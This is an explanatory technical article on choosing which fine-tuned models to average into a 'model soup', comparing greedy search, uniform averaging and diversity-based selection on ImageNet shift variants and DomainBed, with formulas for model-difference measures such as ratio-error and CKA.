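# Choosing which fine-tuned models to average: greedy search, diversity-ranked search and robustness to shifted data

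## What does averaging fine-tuned models mean, and why choose among them?

Weight averaging combines several neural networks into one by taking the mean of their weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Researchers mostly apply it to networks that began as copies of the same general-purpose model and were then trained further separately. The combined network takes no more computation to run than one of the originals, and on many image tasks it classifies more accurately than the best of them. The improvement depends on which networks are averaged.

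The networks are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a developer trains a network on a large, general dataset, such as millions of captioned photographs. In fine-tuning, training continues from those weights on a smaller dataset for a particular task, such as telling apart 65 kinds of household and office object. Fine-tuning requires settings called hyperparameters, which nobody can choose reliably in advance. They include how far each training step moves the weights (the learning rate), how long to train, and how heavily to crop or recolour the training images. Even with the same hyperparameters, a different random seed changes the order of the training examples and therefore the final weights. Practitioners therefore run fine-tuning many times and end up with a pool of models that have the same architecture (the same layers, with the same number of weights in the same places) but different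 weight values.

The usual practice was to test every fine-tuned model in the pool on held-out data, keep the best and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) proposed averaging several of the models instead. Earlier work had mostly averaged snapshots from a single training run, but they averaged the final models from independent runs with different hyperparameters. They called the averaged model a "soup" and the models in it its "ingredients", and these terms are still used. A model still under consideration is a candidate. *Enhanced Soups for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) lists the fine-tuning of large language models and the processing of laser-scanner data among the method's later uses.

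### One network or many

Write $f(x, \theta)$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on an input $x$. If $S$ is the set of ingredients, the averaged model has the weights

$$\theta_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

and its prediction is $f(x, \theta_S)$. An older technique, the prediction ensemble, runs every network on the input and averages the outputs. For $M$ networks its prediction is

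$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f(x, \theta_m).$$

An ensemble of 20 networks needs 20 passes for every image and memory for 20 sets of weights, while the averaged model needs one pass and memory for one set. Averaging doesn't reduce the training compute, since all 20 networks have to be trained either way.

Ensembles are still better calibrated than averaged models, meaning their confidence more closely matches how often they are right. Wortsman and colleagues compared both techniques on 20 models that differed only in their random seed, and the ensemble improved calibration while the averaged model did not.

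### Why the average can fail, and why it usually works

Averaging the weights of two good models may not produce a good model. For example, a toy network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, might multiply its input by $a$, replace a negative result with zero, and then multiply by $b$. It turns an input of 1 into 4 whether $a = 1$ and $b = 4$ or $a = 4$ and $b = 1$. Averaging these weights gives $a = b = 2.5$, which turns 1 into 6.25, while a prediction ensemble of the two networks would return 4. Real networks stack many such steps, and two training runs can reach equally accurate solutions whose averaged weights are useless.

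Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed a way to measure this danger. For two trained networks with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, they compute the error of the network $\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2$ for values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The error barrier is the highest error along this line minus the mean error of the two original networks. If the barrier is close to zero (they allowed up to two percentage points), the networks have linear mode connectivity.

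Starting from identical random weights was not enough. Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers with the same starting weights, varying only the data order and random image alterations. For every network except the smallest, error at weights between the two trained copies rose to the level of random guessing. This rise disappeared when the copies shared the first part of training before separating. The first 3% was enough for a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, while ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, needed about 20% on the much larger ImageNet dataset.

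Fine-tuned models share a very long pretraining run, so one would expect them to be connected. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested this on chest X-rays and on several styles of picture, including photographs and quick drawings. Pairs of models fine-tuned from one pretrained network generally showed no barrier, and some points between them did slightly better than either model. Pairs trained from random weights showed clear barriers, even when both models started from the same random weights. In most cases the fine-tuned pairs were also much closer together. On clip art the distance between their weights was 178, compared with 822 for pairs trained from scratch, though on X-rays the difference was smaller, at 200 compared with 255.

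Error is usually pictured as the height of a landscape in which each location is a setting of the weights. Models fine-tuned from the same start tend to settle in a single low-error basin. Neyshabur and colleagues define a basin as a region that contains every straight-line mixture of the points inside it and beyond whose edge error rises. An average of models from one basin therefore stays in the basin. Their experiments also showed that two models fine-tuned from the same start made similar mistakes, with fewer errors unique to one of them than in pairs where at least one model was trained from scratch. The shared start that makes averaging possible therefore also limits how different the averaged models can be.

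Fine-tuned models don't always share a single basin. Wortsman and colleagues found barriers between them mainly when the learning rate was high. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found that an average could do worse than the models in it if the hyperparameters were extreme, or if the runs began with different weights in the final classification layer. The single-basin rule looks weaker for text. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that models fine-tuned from one pretrained language model can fall into a small set of basins instead of one.

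### Validation data and shifted data

Choosing which models to average requires a validation set, labelled examples kept out of training and used only to compare models. These examples normally come from the same source as the training data. In use, a model often receives data from other sources, and researchers imitate this with shifted test data, also called out-of-distribution data.

Two kinds of shift matter for averaging. Under covariate shift, the distribution $p(X)$ of inputs changes but the distribution $p(Y \mid X)$ of labels given inputs does not. For example, a classifier whose training images of chairs were all photographs faces covariate shift when it receives a watercolour of a chair, because the image looks different from the training images but the correct label is still "chair".

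Under concept shift, $p(Y \mid X)$ itself changes. The standard image example is Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. In the training data, colour correlates with the label, so a network can score well by relying on it. The test data reverse this correlation, so relying on colour produces wrong answers. Ramé and colleagues found that weight averaging fails on this dataset, although it helps considerably under covariate shift.

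Ramé and colleagues call covariate shift "diversity shift", though it has nothing to do with diversity among models, and they call concept shift "correlation shift". *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses both names but treats diversity shift as somewhat broader than covariate shift. Real datasets can contain both kinds of shift, but one kind dominates in most existing test sets, according to measurements in *OoD-Bench* (2021).

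### The two test beds

Much of the evidence on averaged image models comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers usually treat its official validation images as the test set, so Wortsman and colleagues set aside roughly 2% of the training images for choosing ingredients. They then measured accuracy on ImageNet and on five shifted variants:

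- ImageNetV2 contains new photographs gathered by the original procedure.
- ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.
- ObjectNet contains everyday objects photographed from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.
- ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2, the mildest of these, by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could, with the same photo-sharing site, upload period and instructions to the labellers. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on its 10,000 images across a wide range of models. But the order of the models barely changed, so ordinary ImageNet accuracy remained a good guide to which model was better.

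The other test bed is DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). Each dataset is divided into several domains, which are groups of images that differ in style or origin. The experimenter trains on all domains but one, tests on the one held out, and repeats this until each domain has been held out once. The validation set pools 20% of each training domain, so it contains nothing from the held-out domain. A 2026 paper, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, follows the same protocol.

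OfficeHome is the DomainBed dataset that matters most for comparing ways of choosing ingredients. It has 65 categories of office and household objects, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes its four domains: art (paintings, sketches and ornament), clip art, product pictures without a background, and ordinary camera photographs. Covariate shift dominates because an object's appearance changes between domains but its label does not. Some domains are much harder than others. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ordinary training on three domains and tested on the fourth, accuracy was 77.3% on photographs, 76.5% on product pictures, 62.7% on art and 53.4% on clip art.

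They also compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for unfamiliar domains, training 45,900 networks in all. None of the eight beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. Weight averaging did better, and in 2022 Ramé and colleagues described averaging weights along a single training run as the best available approach on the benchmark.

### The selection problem

*Understanding the Role of Functional Diversity in Weight-Ensembling* (Rojas and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) used OfficeHome to compare ways of choosing which models to average. Each domain was hidden in turn, with ten trials per hidden domain, and each trial fine-tuned 40 copies of a pretrained ResNet-50. A pool of 40 models has $2^{40} - 1$ non-empty subsets, or about 1.1 trillion, each giving a different averaged model. Testing them all at one second each would take around 35,000 years.

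Averaging the whole pool works when all the models are good, but a single bad one can spoil the result. In an average of five, an outlier pulls every weight a fifth of the way towards its own value. If the outlier lies in another basin, this may be far enough to move the average over a barrier. Wortsman and colleagues saw a modest drop of this sort with 72 fine-tuned copies of CLIP, a network pretrained on images paired with text. The average of all 72 scored 79.97% on ImageNet, below the 80.38% of the best single model. Ramé and colleagues likewise blamed a few bad runs for weak results from full averages on two of their five DomainBed datasets.

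On the five shifted sets, though, the same average of 72 models scored 51.45%, against 47.83% for the best single model. Choosing between them by ImageNet accuracy would have meant keeping the single model and losing more than three and a half points on shifted data. ImageNet accuracy is also a weak guide when comparing individual models. The second-best of the 72 trailed the best by half a point on ImageNet and by four points on the shifted sets. The stable rankings that Recht and colleagues found on ImageNetV2 are weak evidence of how large the differences will be under stronger shifts.

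Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz estimated how much accuracy is lost by selecting models without data from the hidden domain. They compared this with selection that used such data, which they do not regard as a valid way to run the benchmark. With ordinary training, using the data raised average accuracy over the seven datasets from 67.0% to 68.9%. It raised accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7% on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from camera traps, but did not raise it on OfficeHome. These figures are for choosing a single model from 20 runs. There are far more possible subsets than single models, so there are more chances for validation accuracy to be misleading.

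Practical methods test only a tiny share of the subsets. The usual one, greedy search, goes through the candidates once in order of validation accuracy and keeps each one that does not lower the average's accuracy. The diversity-ranked search of Rojas and Alvarez-Melis first tries the candidates that differ most from the current average, but it still uses validation data from the training domains to accept or reject each one.

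## How does greedy search by validation accuracy work, and how well does it do on shifted data?

In 2022 Wortsman and colleagues made greedy search their main method for choosing which models to average, and compared it with a uniform average of every model in the pool. Ramé and colleagues used the same procedure that year and called it "restricted" selection.

### The procedure

The input is a pool of $k$ models, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$, fine-tuned from one pretrained model. The search then runs as follows:

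1. Measure the validation accuracy of every model and sort the models from highest to lowest.
2. Start with an empty set of ingredients, $S$.
3. Take the next model $\theta_i$ on the list and average it with the models already in $S$.
4. Add $\theta_i$ to $S$ if $\text{ValAcc}(\theta_{S \cup \{i\}}) \geq \text{ValAcc}(\theta_S)$. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to the end of the list, then return the average of the models in $S$.

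The search always includes the top model, because there is no earlier average to compare it with. It also includes any model that leaves validation accuracy unchanged. All selected models have equal weight in the final average, whatever their rank.

Because the models are sorted by validation accuracy, the search starts with the best one. No later step can lower the validation score, so the final average is at least as accurate on the validation images as the best single model. This is the method's only guarantee, and it applies only to those images. The average may do slightly worse than the single model on new images from the same source, and there is no guarantee of how it will do on shifted data. If the search takes the models in random order, even the validation guarantee is lost, because a search that starts from a weak model can end with a lower score than the best model's.

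The search goes through the list once and never reconsiders a model it has rejected. Suppose three models score 80.0%, 79.5% and 79.0%. If the average of the first two scores 79.8%, the search discards the 79.5% model. It then averages the other two, and if that average scores 80.4%, it returns that pair, even if all three would have reached 81%. The search also never removes a model it has accepted, even if later additions make that model harmful to the average.

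A candidate's chances also depend on when its turn comes. If $S$ already has $n$ ingredients, adding $\theta_i$ changes the average by

$$\theta_{S \cup \{i\}} - \theta_S = \frac{\theta_i - \theta_S}{n+1}.$$

The second ingredient moves the average halfway towards itself, while the tenth moves it only a tenth of the way. A model with unusual weights may therefore fail the test if it is tried early, even though it might have passed later.

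Selection takes little compute compared with training. In *Learning Scalable Model Soup on a Single GPU*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) timed greedy search on the 72 fine-tuned CLIP models that Wortsman and colleagues had released. It took 143 passes over the validation set, 72 to sort the models and 71 to test every model after the top one. At 24 seconds a pass, the search took just under an hour on one graphics processor and needed 3 GB of memory. Fine-tuning each model had taken about four hours of processor time, or nearly 300 hours for all 72.

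### ImageNet and its shifted variants

For their main experiment, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP with 87 million weights, 72 times. They chose the hyperparameters for each run at random, with learning rates that differed by up to a factor of 100 and between four and sixteen passes over the training data. Greedy search kept only five of the 72 models.

The table gives accuracy in percent. It also includes two averages with learned weights, where gradient descent on the validation set determined each model's share, either for the whole network or separately for each layer.

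| Model | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform average of all 72 | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy search | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Greedy search in random order | 80.79 | 51.30 |
| Learned weights | 80.89 | 51.07 |
| Learned weights for each layer | 81.37 | 50.87 |

Greedy search, which chooses ingredients by ImageNet accuracy, beat the best single model by 0.65 points on ImageNet and by 2.92 points on the shifted sets. But its gain on the shifted sets was about a fifth smaller than that of the uniform average, which involves no selection. Ranking the five averages by accuracy on shifted data almost exactly reverses their ImageNet ranking. The two prediction ensembles in the same comparison show a similar trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on shifted data.

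Wortsman and colleagues also ran the search with the models in three random orders. The pool and the acceptance test stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of sorting. In this pool, when the search tried models from highest to lowest validation accuracy, accuracy was 0.24 points higher on ImageNet than with random ordering, but 0.55 points lower on the shifted sets. The spread between random orders was only 0.05 points on ImageNet and 0.16 on the shifted sets.

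These results come from one pool of models, and the averages differ by less than a point on shifted data. When Wortsman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller numbers of CLIP models, they described greedy search and the uniform average as comparable on shifted data, with greedy search ahead on ImageNet. Selecting models by ImageNet accuracy therefore seems to have brought no extra robustness over averaging all of them, though it is less certain whether it reliably reduces robustness.

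Greedy search also improved accuracy with much stronger models. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-G/14, a large image network pretrained on Google's JFT-3B collection, 58 times. The search kept 14 of these models, and the model made by averaging them scored 90.94% on ImageNet, a record when they first submitted the paper, and 85.02% on the shifted sets. The single model with the best validation accuracy scored 90.72% and 84.38%. Picking the best single model for each test set after seeing the results, which gives single models an unfair advantage, raised those scores only to 90.78% and 84.68%.

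The 14 models that greedy search selected were trained with different learning rates, loss functions and image alterations, so the method doesn't necessarily pick near-copies. It skipped the models trained with one variant of sharpness-aware minimization because adding them greatly lowered validation accuracy. The comparison shows that greedy search improves on a single strong model under shift, but it doesn't include a uniform average of all 58 models, which might have done better still, as it did with CLIP.

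A later run with BASIC-L, another large network pretrained on images and text, gave a similar result. Greedy search over 20 models reached 90.98% on ImageNet and 86.40% on the shifted sets, compared with 90.83% and 85.63% for the model with the best validation accuracy.

The uniform average did badly on text. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned five language models from the BERT and T5 families 32 times on each of four classification tasks, with learning rates that differed by up to a factor of 1,000. The uniform average did not beat the best single model in any of the 20 combinations. On CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, the best BERT-base model scored 59.1 on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing, and the uniform average scored 0. On RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the uniform average of the T5-large models fell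 to 50.2%, which is about chance. Greedy search over the same models reached 84.8%, compared with 82.7% for the best single model.

Greedy search beat the best single model in ten of the 20 combinations and matched it in the other ten. Its main value on these pools was keeping bad runs out of the average. The text experiments did not include shifted data, so they show only how much an unfiltered average can hurt performance on ordinary data.

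### Greedy and uniform averages on DomainBed

The methods perform more similarly on DomainBed, because Ramé and colleagues deliberately kept the hyperparameters within a mild range. They fine-tuned 20 ResNet-50 networks for each held-out domain and repeated this with three different splits of the data into training and validation sets.

They also tried two starting points for the final classification layer. In one, all runs started from the same random values. In the other, known as linear probing, they first trained the final layer while keeping the rest of the network fixed, then started all runs from the result. The table gives the mean accuracy over held-out domains, in percent.

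| Starting layer and method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random: best single model | 85.5 | 77.6 | 67.4 | 48.3 | 44.1 |
| Random: greedy search | 87.9 | 79.2 | 70.5 | 50.5 | 46.7 |
| Random: uniform average | 88.8 | 79.1 | 71.0 | 48.9 | 46.1 |
| Linear probing: best single model | 85.9 | 78.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Linear probing: greedy search | 88.0 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 51.6 | 47.7 |
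| Linear probing: uniform average | 88.7 | 78.4 | 72.1 | 51.4 | 47.4 |

On every dataset, both kinds of average beat the single model with the best validation accuracy, by 0.3 to 3.6 points. With either starting point, the uniform average beats greedy search by 0.5 to 0.9 points on PACS (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and OfficeHome. The two are level on VLCS, which contains photographs from four older collections.

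With a random starting layer, greedy search leads by 1.6 points on Terra Incognita, the camera-trap photographs, and by 0.6 on DomainNet, a much larger set of pictures in several styles. Bad runs weakened the full average on these two datasets, and greedy search filters such runs out. When linear probing sets the starting layer instead, the leads fall to 0.2 and 0.3 points, and the gap on Terra Incognita is smaller than the variation between data divisions. A better starting layer probably leaves fewer bad runs to remove, so selection helps less.

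Across all five datasets, the two methods are practically tied. With a random layer, greedy search reaches 67.0% and the uniform average 66.8%. With linear probing, they reach 67.5% and 67.6%. Validation accuracy from the training domains can evidently identify a broken model, but it is much less useful for choosing among sound ones. On PACS and OfficeHome, it led greedy search to discard models that would have helped.

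Uniform averaging also has the practical advantage of needing no common validation set. Ramé and colleagues pooled the runs from all three data divisions and averaged 60 models, which raised OfficeHome accuracy to 71.6% with a random layer and 72.8% with linear probing. They couldn't apply greedy search to this pool because images held out in one division were training data in another.

### Removing the best models from the pool

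Greedy search starts with the top-ranked model, so its result may depend heavily on a few good runs. Li and colleagues tested this by removing the models with the highest validation accuracy from the pool of 72 CLIP models and running the search on the rest. With the full pool, greedy search scored 81.03% on ImageNet. It scored 80.78% without the top two models, 80.08% without the top 22 and 79.70% without the top 42.

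The last figure is below the 79.97% that the uniform average reaches with all 72 models. Some decline is unavoidable, because the pool gets smaller as well as weaker. Li and colleagues also ran their own method, MEHL-Soup+, on the same reduced pools. It learns a separate coefficient for each model in each layer and allows negative coefficients, which push the average away from a model. Its accuracy fell only from 81.62% to 81.01% when they removed the top 42 models. The remaining 30 could therefore still be combined to beat the best single model in the original pool, but greedy search, which can only include a model at full weight or leave it out, did not find such a combination.

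These scores on ordinary ImageNet test images show that greedy search relies on strong candidates, but they don't measure how removing those candidates would affect accuracy on shifted data.

### Selection noise

The acceptance test compares two accuracies measured on a limited number of images, so chance can decide the outcome. Let $q$ be the share of validation images on which exactly one of two averages is right, and let $d$ be the true difference in their accuracy. With $n$ images, the standard error of the measured difference is

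$$\sqrt{\frac{q - d^2}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}.$$

If two averages disagree in this way on 4% of 1,000 images, or 40 images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is $\sqrt{0.04/1000}$, or about 0.6 percentage points. If one average is right on 23 of those images and the other on 17, the measured gain is also 0.6 points, but two equally good models would often produce a split that uneven.

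Many steps of a greedy search involve smaller effects than this. With a standard error of 0.6 points, a candidate that would truly lower accuracy by 0.3 points has roughly a one-in-three chance of passing the test. A candidate that would truly raise accuracy by 0.3 points has about the same chance of failing, and the search never tries a failed candidate again.

Later decisions in the search are noisier relative to the effects being measured. Each new ingredient moves the average a shorter distance, so its true effect shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/(n_S+1)$, where $n_S$ is the number of ingredients already present. The number of images on which the old and new averages disagree shrinks at about the same rate, but the standard error depends on the square root of that number, so it falls more slowly. Repeated testing also makes the final validation score too optimistic, because the search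 keeps additions that happened to suit the validation images.

This matters more when the validation set is small. Two percent of the ImageNet training data is more than 20,000 images, so the standard error in the example falls to less than 0.15 points, too little to explain the 0.65-point gain from greedy search with CLIP. RTE has only 277 validation examples, so the standard error there would be 1.2 points. The 0.7-point gain that Wortsman and colleagues report on RTE for BERT-base corresponds to two examples.

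Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HR-Merge*, worked out how much a choice of this kind could cost on new data. They merge models trained for different tasks, which is a different problem, but their last step resembles the acceptance test. It compares several strengths of a correction on validation data, including a strength of zero, so the chosen model can never score below the uncorrected one on that data. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss in expected accuracy is no more than

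$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{\rho}L}{n-1}} + \frac{14L}{3(n-1)}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2|\mathcal{C}|}{\delta}.$$

Here $\hat{\rho}$ is the share of validation examples on which the two models give different answers, and $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of options compared. The possible loss grows when the models disagree more often or the experimenter tries more options, and shrinks with more validation data.

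In their experiments, the models disagreed on 0.9% to 4.2% of examples, and the multi-task version of the bound allowed a loss of 8 to 16 points, more than any gain they measured. Actual losses are likely to be far smaller than this worst case. In one check, a slightly different setting scored better on validation data but lost 0.09 points on the test set. The proof also assumes that validation and test examples come from the same distribution, so the bound does not apply to shifted data.

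A larger validation set makes the accuracy estimates less noisy, but it can't correct for the difference between the validation images and the shifted ones. In the CLIP experiment, the validation set was large, yet the greedy average was still less accurate than the uniform average on the shifted sets.

### Selecting with examples of the shifted data

The direct remedy is to measure validation accuracy on the shifted data itself. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* with four versions of one image network. They had trained three of them to withstand adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image calculated to cause an error. Training limited the largest change to any pixel for one version, the sum of all changes for another, and the sum of their squares for the third. The fourth had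 ordinary fine-tuning.

Croce and colleagues gave each of four models a weight from −0.4 to 1.4, in steps of 0.2, instead of just including or excluding it. The weights had to add up to one, which left 460 possible mixtures. They scored each mixture on about 1,000 labelled images from each of eight datasets: ImageNet, a relabelled version of it, and six shifted variants. They then compared the best mixture for each dataset with the mixture that had the best average over all eight.

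Choosing a separate mixture for each dataset gave a mean accuracy of 64.24%, compared with 59.46% for the single mixture. Most of this difference comes from Conflict Stimuli, a dataset in which an object's shape belongs to one category and its surface texture to another. Accuracy there rose from 38.52% to 67.03%, but Croce and colleagues used all 1,280 of its images to choose the mixture, so this score doesn't come from held-out data. Over the other seven datasets, the mean gain was 1.4 points. The gain was 4.0 points on ImageNet-A and 2.6 on ImageNet-R, but there was no gain on ImageNetV2, the mildest shift.

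The method needs few labels. In a separate test, Croce and colleagues used between 10 and 500 labelled images to choose mixtures, repeated each choice 50 times and measured accuracy on 500 other images. With about 100 images, the results were already good and varied little. Selection noise matters less here because the mixtures can differ in accuracy by many percentage points, and picking the slightly worse of two nearly equal mixtures barely lowers accuracy.

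*Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (Buades and Lisani, 2026) starts from only three sets of weights: the pretrained CLIP ViT-B/32 and two copies fine-tuned on ImageNet. Its search uses the pretrained weights as a fixed reference point. Wortsman and colleagues had earlier found that mixing an averaged model with the pretrained weights could further raise accuracy on shifted data.

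The search starts with three candidates: the two fine-tuned models and their average. It tries moving each candidate towards or away from the pretrained weights by 20% to 80% of the gap, and keeps a move if validation accuracy rises. It then averages the three improved candidates and repeats the process with moves of 1% to 4%. The search needs about 60 evaluations and no further training. Buades and Lisani ran it four times, using validation images from a different dataset each time. For each shifted dataset, they used a random 20% of the images for selection and the other 80% for testing.

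| Model | Images used for selection | ImageNet | Mean of ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | none | 63.34 | 47.24 |
| Better fine-tuned model | none | 78.40 | 41.86 |
| Average of the two fine-tuned models | none | 78.97 | 43.58 |
| Model Stock | none | 79.67 | 48.85 |
| Anchored search | ImageNet | 79.46 | 47.49 |
| Anchored search | ImageNet-A | 76.35 | 51.83 |
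| Anchored search | ImageNet-R | 71.31 | 51.36 |
| Anchored search | ImageNet-Sketch | 77.21 | 51.91 |

When the search used ImageNet images, it did worse on shifted data than Model Stock, an earlier method that combines the same three models by a fixed geometric rule. Selecting by ImageNet accuracy gave no advantage under shift over a method without selection, as in the 2022 comparison of greedy search with the uniform average. When the search used images from any of the shifted sets, it beat Model Stock on the shifted average by 2.5 to 3.1 points but lost 2.5 to 8.4 points of ImageNet accuracy.

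These results show adaptation to a known shift, and both papers describe it that way. The labelled images indicate which shift the model will face, and the best mixture depends on that shift. On datasets close to ImageNet, Croce and colleagues' best mixtures gave the ordinary network a weight of 0.8 or 1. On Conflict Stimuli they gave it −0.4, the lowest value allowed. Someone who doesn't know which kind of image the model will face can't choose between these weights in advance. Even the single mixture that Croce and colleagues used for comparison depended on labels from all eight datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ruled out this kind of selection for DomainBed.

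There is some evidence that the anchored search also helps on shifts other than the known one. When Buades and Lisani selected with ImageNet-A images, accuracy on ImageNet-R rose to 71.50%, the same as when they selected with ImageNet-R, compared with 67.10% for Model Stock. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 47.06% to 48.28%. This is probably because fine-tuning had reduced accuracy on all three sets, most severely on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, and moving back towards the pretrained weights recovers much of the lost accuracy on all of them at once. The large losses on ImageNet fit that explanation. If it is right, the search should also help on other shifts that the pretrained model handles better than its fine-tuned copies, but there is no reason to expect a benefit on shifts where the pretrained model is weak.

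## How is the difference between two models measured?

A search that favours dissimilar models needs a way to measure how much two models differ. Researchers compare the models' predictions, internal features or weights. These comparisons can give conflicting results, because models with distant weights may predict almost the same labels, and equally accurate models may misclassify different images. The measures also differ in the data they need.

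| Measure | What it compares | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | Predicted labels | Inputs without labels |
| Cohen's kappa | Predicted labels, allowing for chance | Inputs without labels |
| KL divergence | Predicted probabilities | Inputs without labels |
| Ratio-error | Errors | Labelled examples |
| Complement of centered kernel alignment | Features | Inputs without labels |
| Squared Euclidean distance | Weights | None |
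| Angle between fine-tuning updates | Changes from the pretrained weights | None, apart from the pretrained weights |

### Comparing predictions

The disagreement rate is the share of inputs to which two models give different labels. If $\hat{y}_A(x_i)$ is the label that model $A$ predicts for input $x_i$, then over $N$ inputs

$$D(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_A(x_i) \neq \hat{y}_B(x_i)\right],$$

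where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Another version, common in work on ensembles, counts only the inputs where exactly one model is right, so it needs labels. With two categories the versions are identical. With the 65 categories of OfficeHome, one model may take a mug for a bucket while the other takes it for a lamp, and only the label-free version counts this as a difference.

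Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance. Let $p_o$ be the share of inputs on which the models agree, and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree if each kept its overall label frequencies but assigned the labels independently of the other. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad 1 - \kappa = \frac{1 - p_o}{1 - p_e}.$$

The measure of difference is $1-\kappa$, the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. The correction for chance is large when there are few categories. If two models disagree on 20% of inputs and use all labels equally often, $1-\kappa$ is 0.40 with two categories and 0.203 with 65.

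Both measures ignore confidence. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence includes it by comparing the probabilities $p_A(c \mid x)$ and $p_B(c \mid x)$ that the models give to each category $c$:

$$\text{KL}(A \,\|\, B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_c p_A(c \mid x_i)\,\ln\frac{p_A(c \mid x_i)}{p_B(c \mid x_i)}.$$

Suppose that $A$ gives "chair" a probability of 0.9 and $B$ gives it 0.6, with "table" as the only alternative. Both predict "chair", so they don't disagree, but the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(A \| B)$ is 0.23. The reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(B \| A)$, is 0.31, so anyone using this measure has to choose a direction or average the two.

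Ratio-error is the main measure in the research on choosing models to average. Ramé and colleagues took it from a 2003 paper by Aksela on selecting classifiers for committees, and Rojas and Alvarez-Melis then adopted it for their search. It divides the number of errors that only one of the two models makes by the number that both make:

$$d_D(A,B) = \frac{N_{\text{unshared}}}{N_{\text{shared}}}.$$

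The value is 0 if the models are wrong on exactly the same inputs, 1 if both are wrong on half of the inputs that at least one gets wrong, and undefined if they are never wrong on the same input. An input counts as a shared error even when the models give it different wrong labels.

### Comparing features and weights

A network's features are the numbers that one of its inner layers computes from an input. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the features of two networks on the same $N$ inputs. Let $F_A$ be a table with one row for each input and one column for each feature of network $A$, after subtracting each column's mean, and let $F_B$ be the same for network $B$. Then

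$$\text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert F_B^{\top}F_A \rVert_F^2}{\lVert F_A^{\top}F_A \rVert_F\,\lVert F_B^{\top}F_B \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is high if pairs of images with similar features in one network also have similar features in the other. It is 1 when the two tables differ only in the order or overall scale of their columns. The measure of difference is $1-\text{CKA}$, which Ramé and colleagues computed from the last layer before classification as a check on their results with ratio-error. Two networks can differ on this measure and still predict the same labels, because their final layers may turn different features into the same answer.

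*SimMerge* (Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues, 2026) compares the inner layers of language models more directly, by taking the cosine between two models' activations at each layer and averaging it over layers and inputs. The cosine depends on the order of the features, so this comparison presumably works only because the models share a pretrained base and their features still roughly correspond.

Weights can be compared without running the networks. Rojas and Alvarez-Melis use the squared Euclidean distance

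$$d_E(A,B) = \lVert \theta_A - \theta_B \rVert_2^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. It treats every weight as equally important, whatever its effect on the output. The two equivalent toy networks described earlier, with weights of 1 and 4 in opposite orders, are a squared distance of 18 apart. Models fine-tuned from one start are less likely to differ in such an empty way, but distance still doesn't show whether their predictions differ.

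The angle between fine-tuning updates separates the direction of training from its length. If $\theta_0$ is the pretrained model, the update of model $A$ is $\tau_A = \theta_A - \theta_0$, and the angle $\varphi$ between two updates satisfies

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{\tau_A \cdot \tau_B}{\lVert\tau_A\rVert\,\lVert\tau_B\rVert}.$$

The squared distance between the models combines this angle with the lengths of both updates:

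$$d_E(A,B) = \lVert\tau_A\rVert^2 + \lVert\tau_B\rVert^2 - 2\lVert\tau_A\rVert\lVert\tau_B\rVert\cos\varphi.$$

The squared distance between two updates of lengths 1 and 3 in the same direction is 4, and so is the squared distance between two updates of length 1.41 at right angles. In the first pair, the runs differ only in how far they moved. A search that favours distant weights may therefore favour runs with high learning rates, which are the most prone to error barriers.

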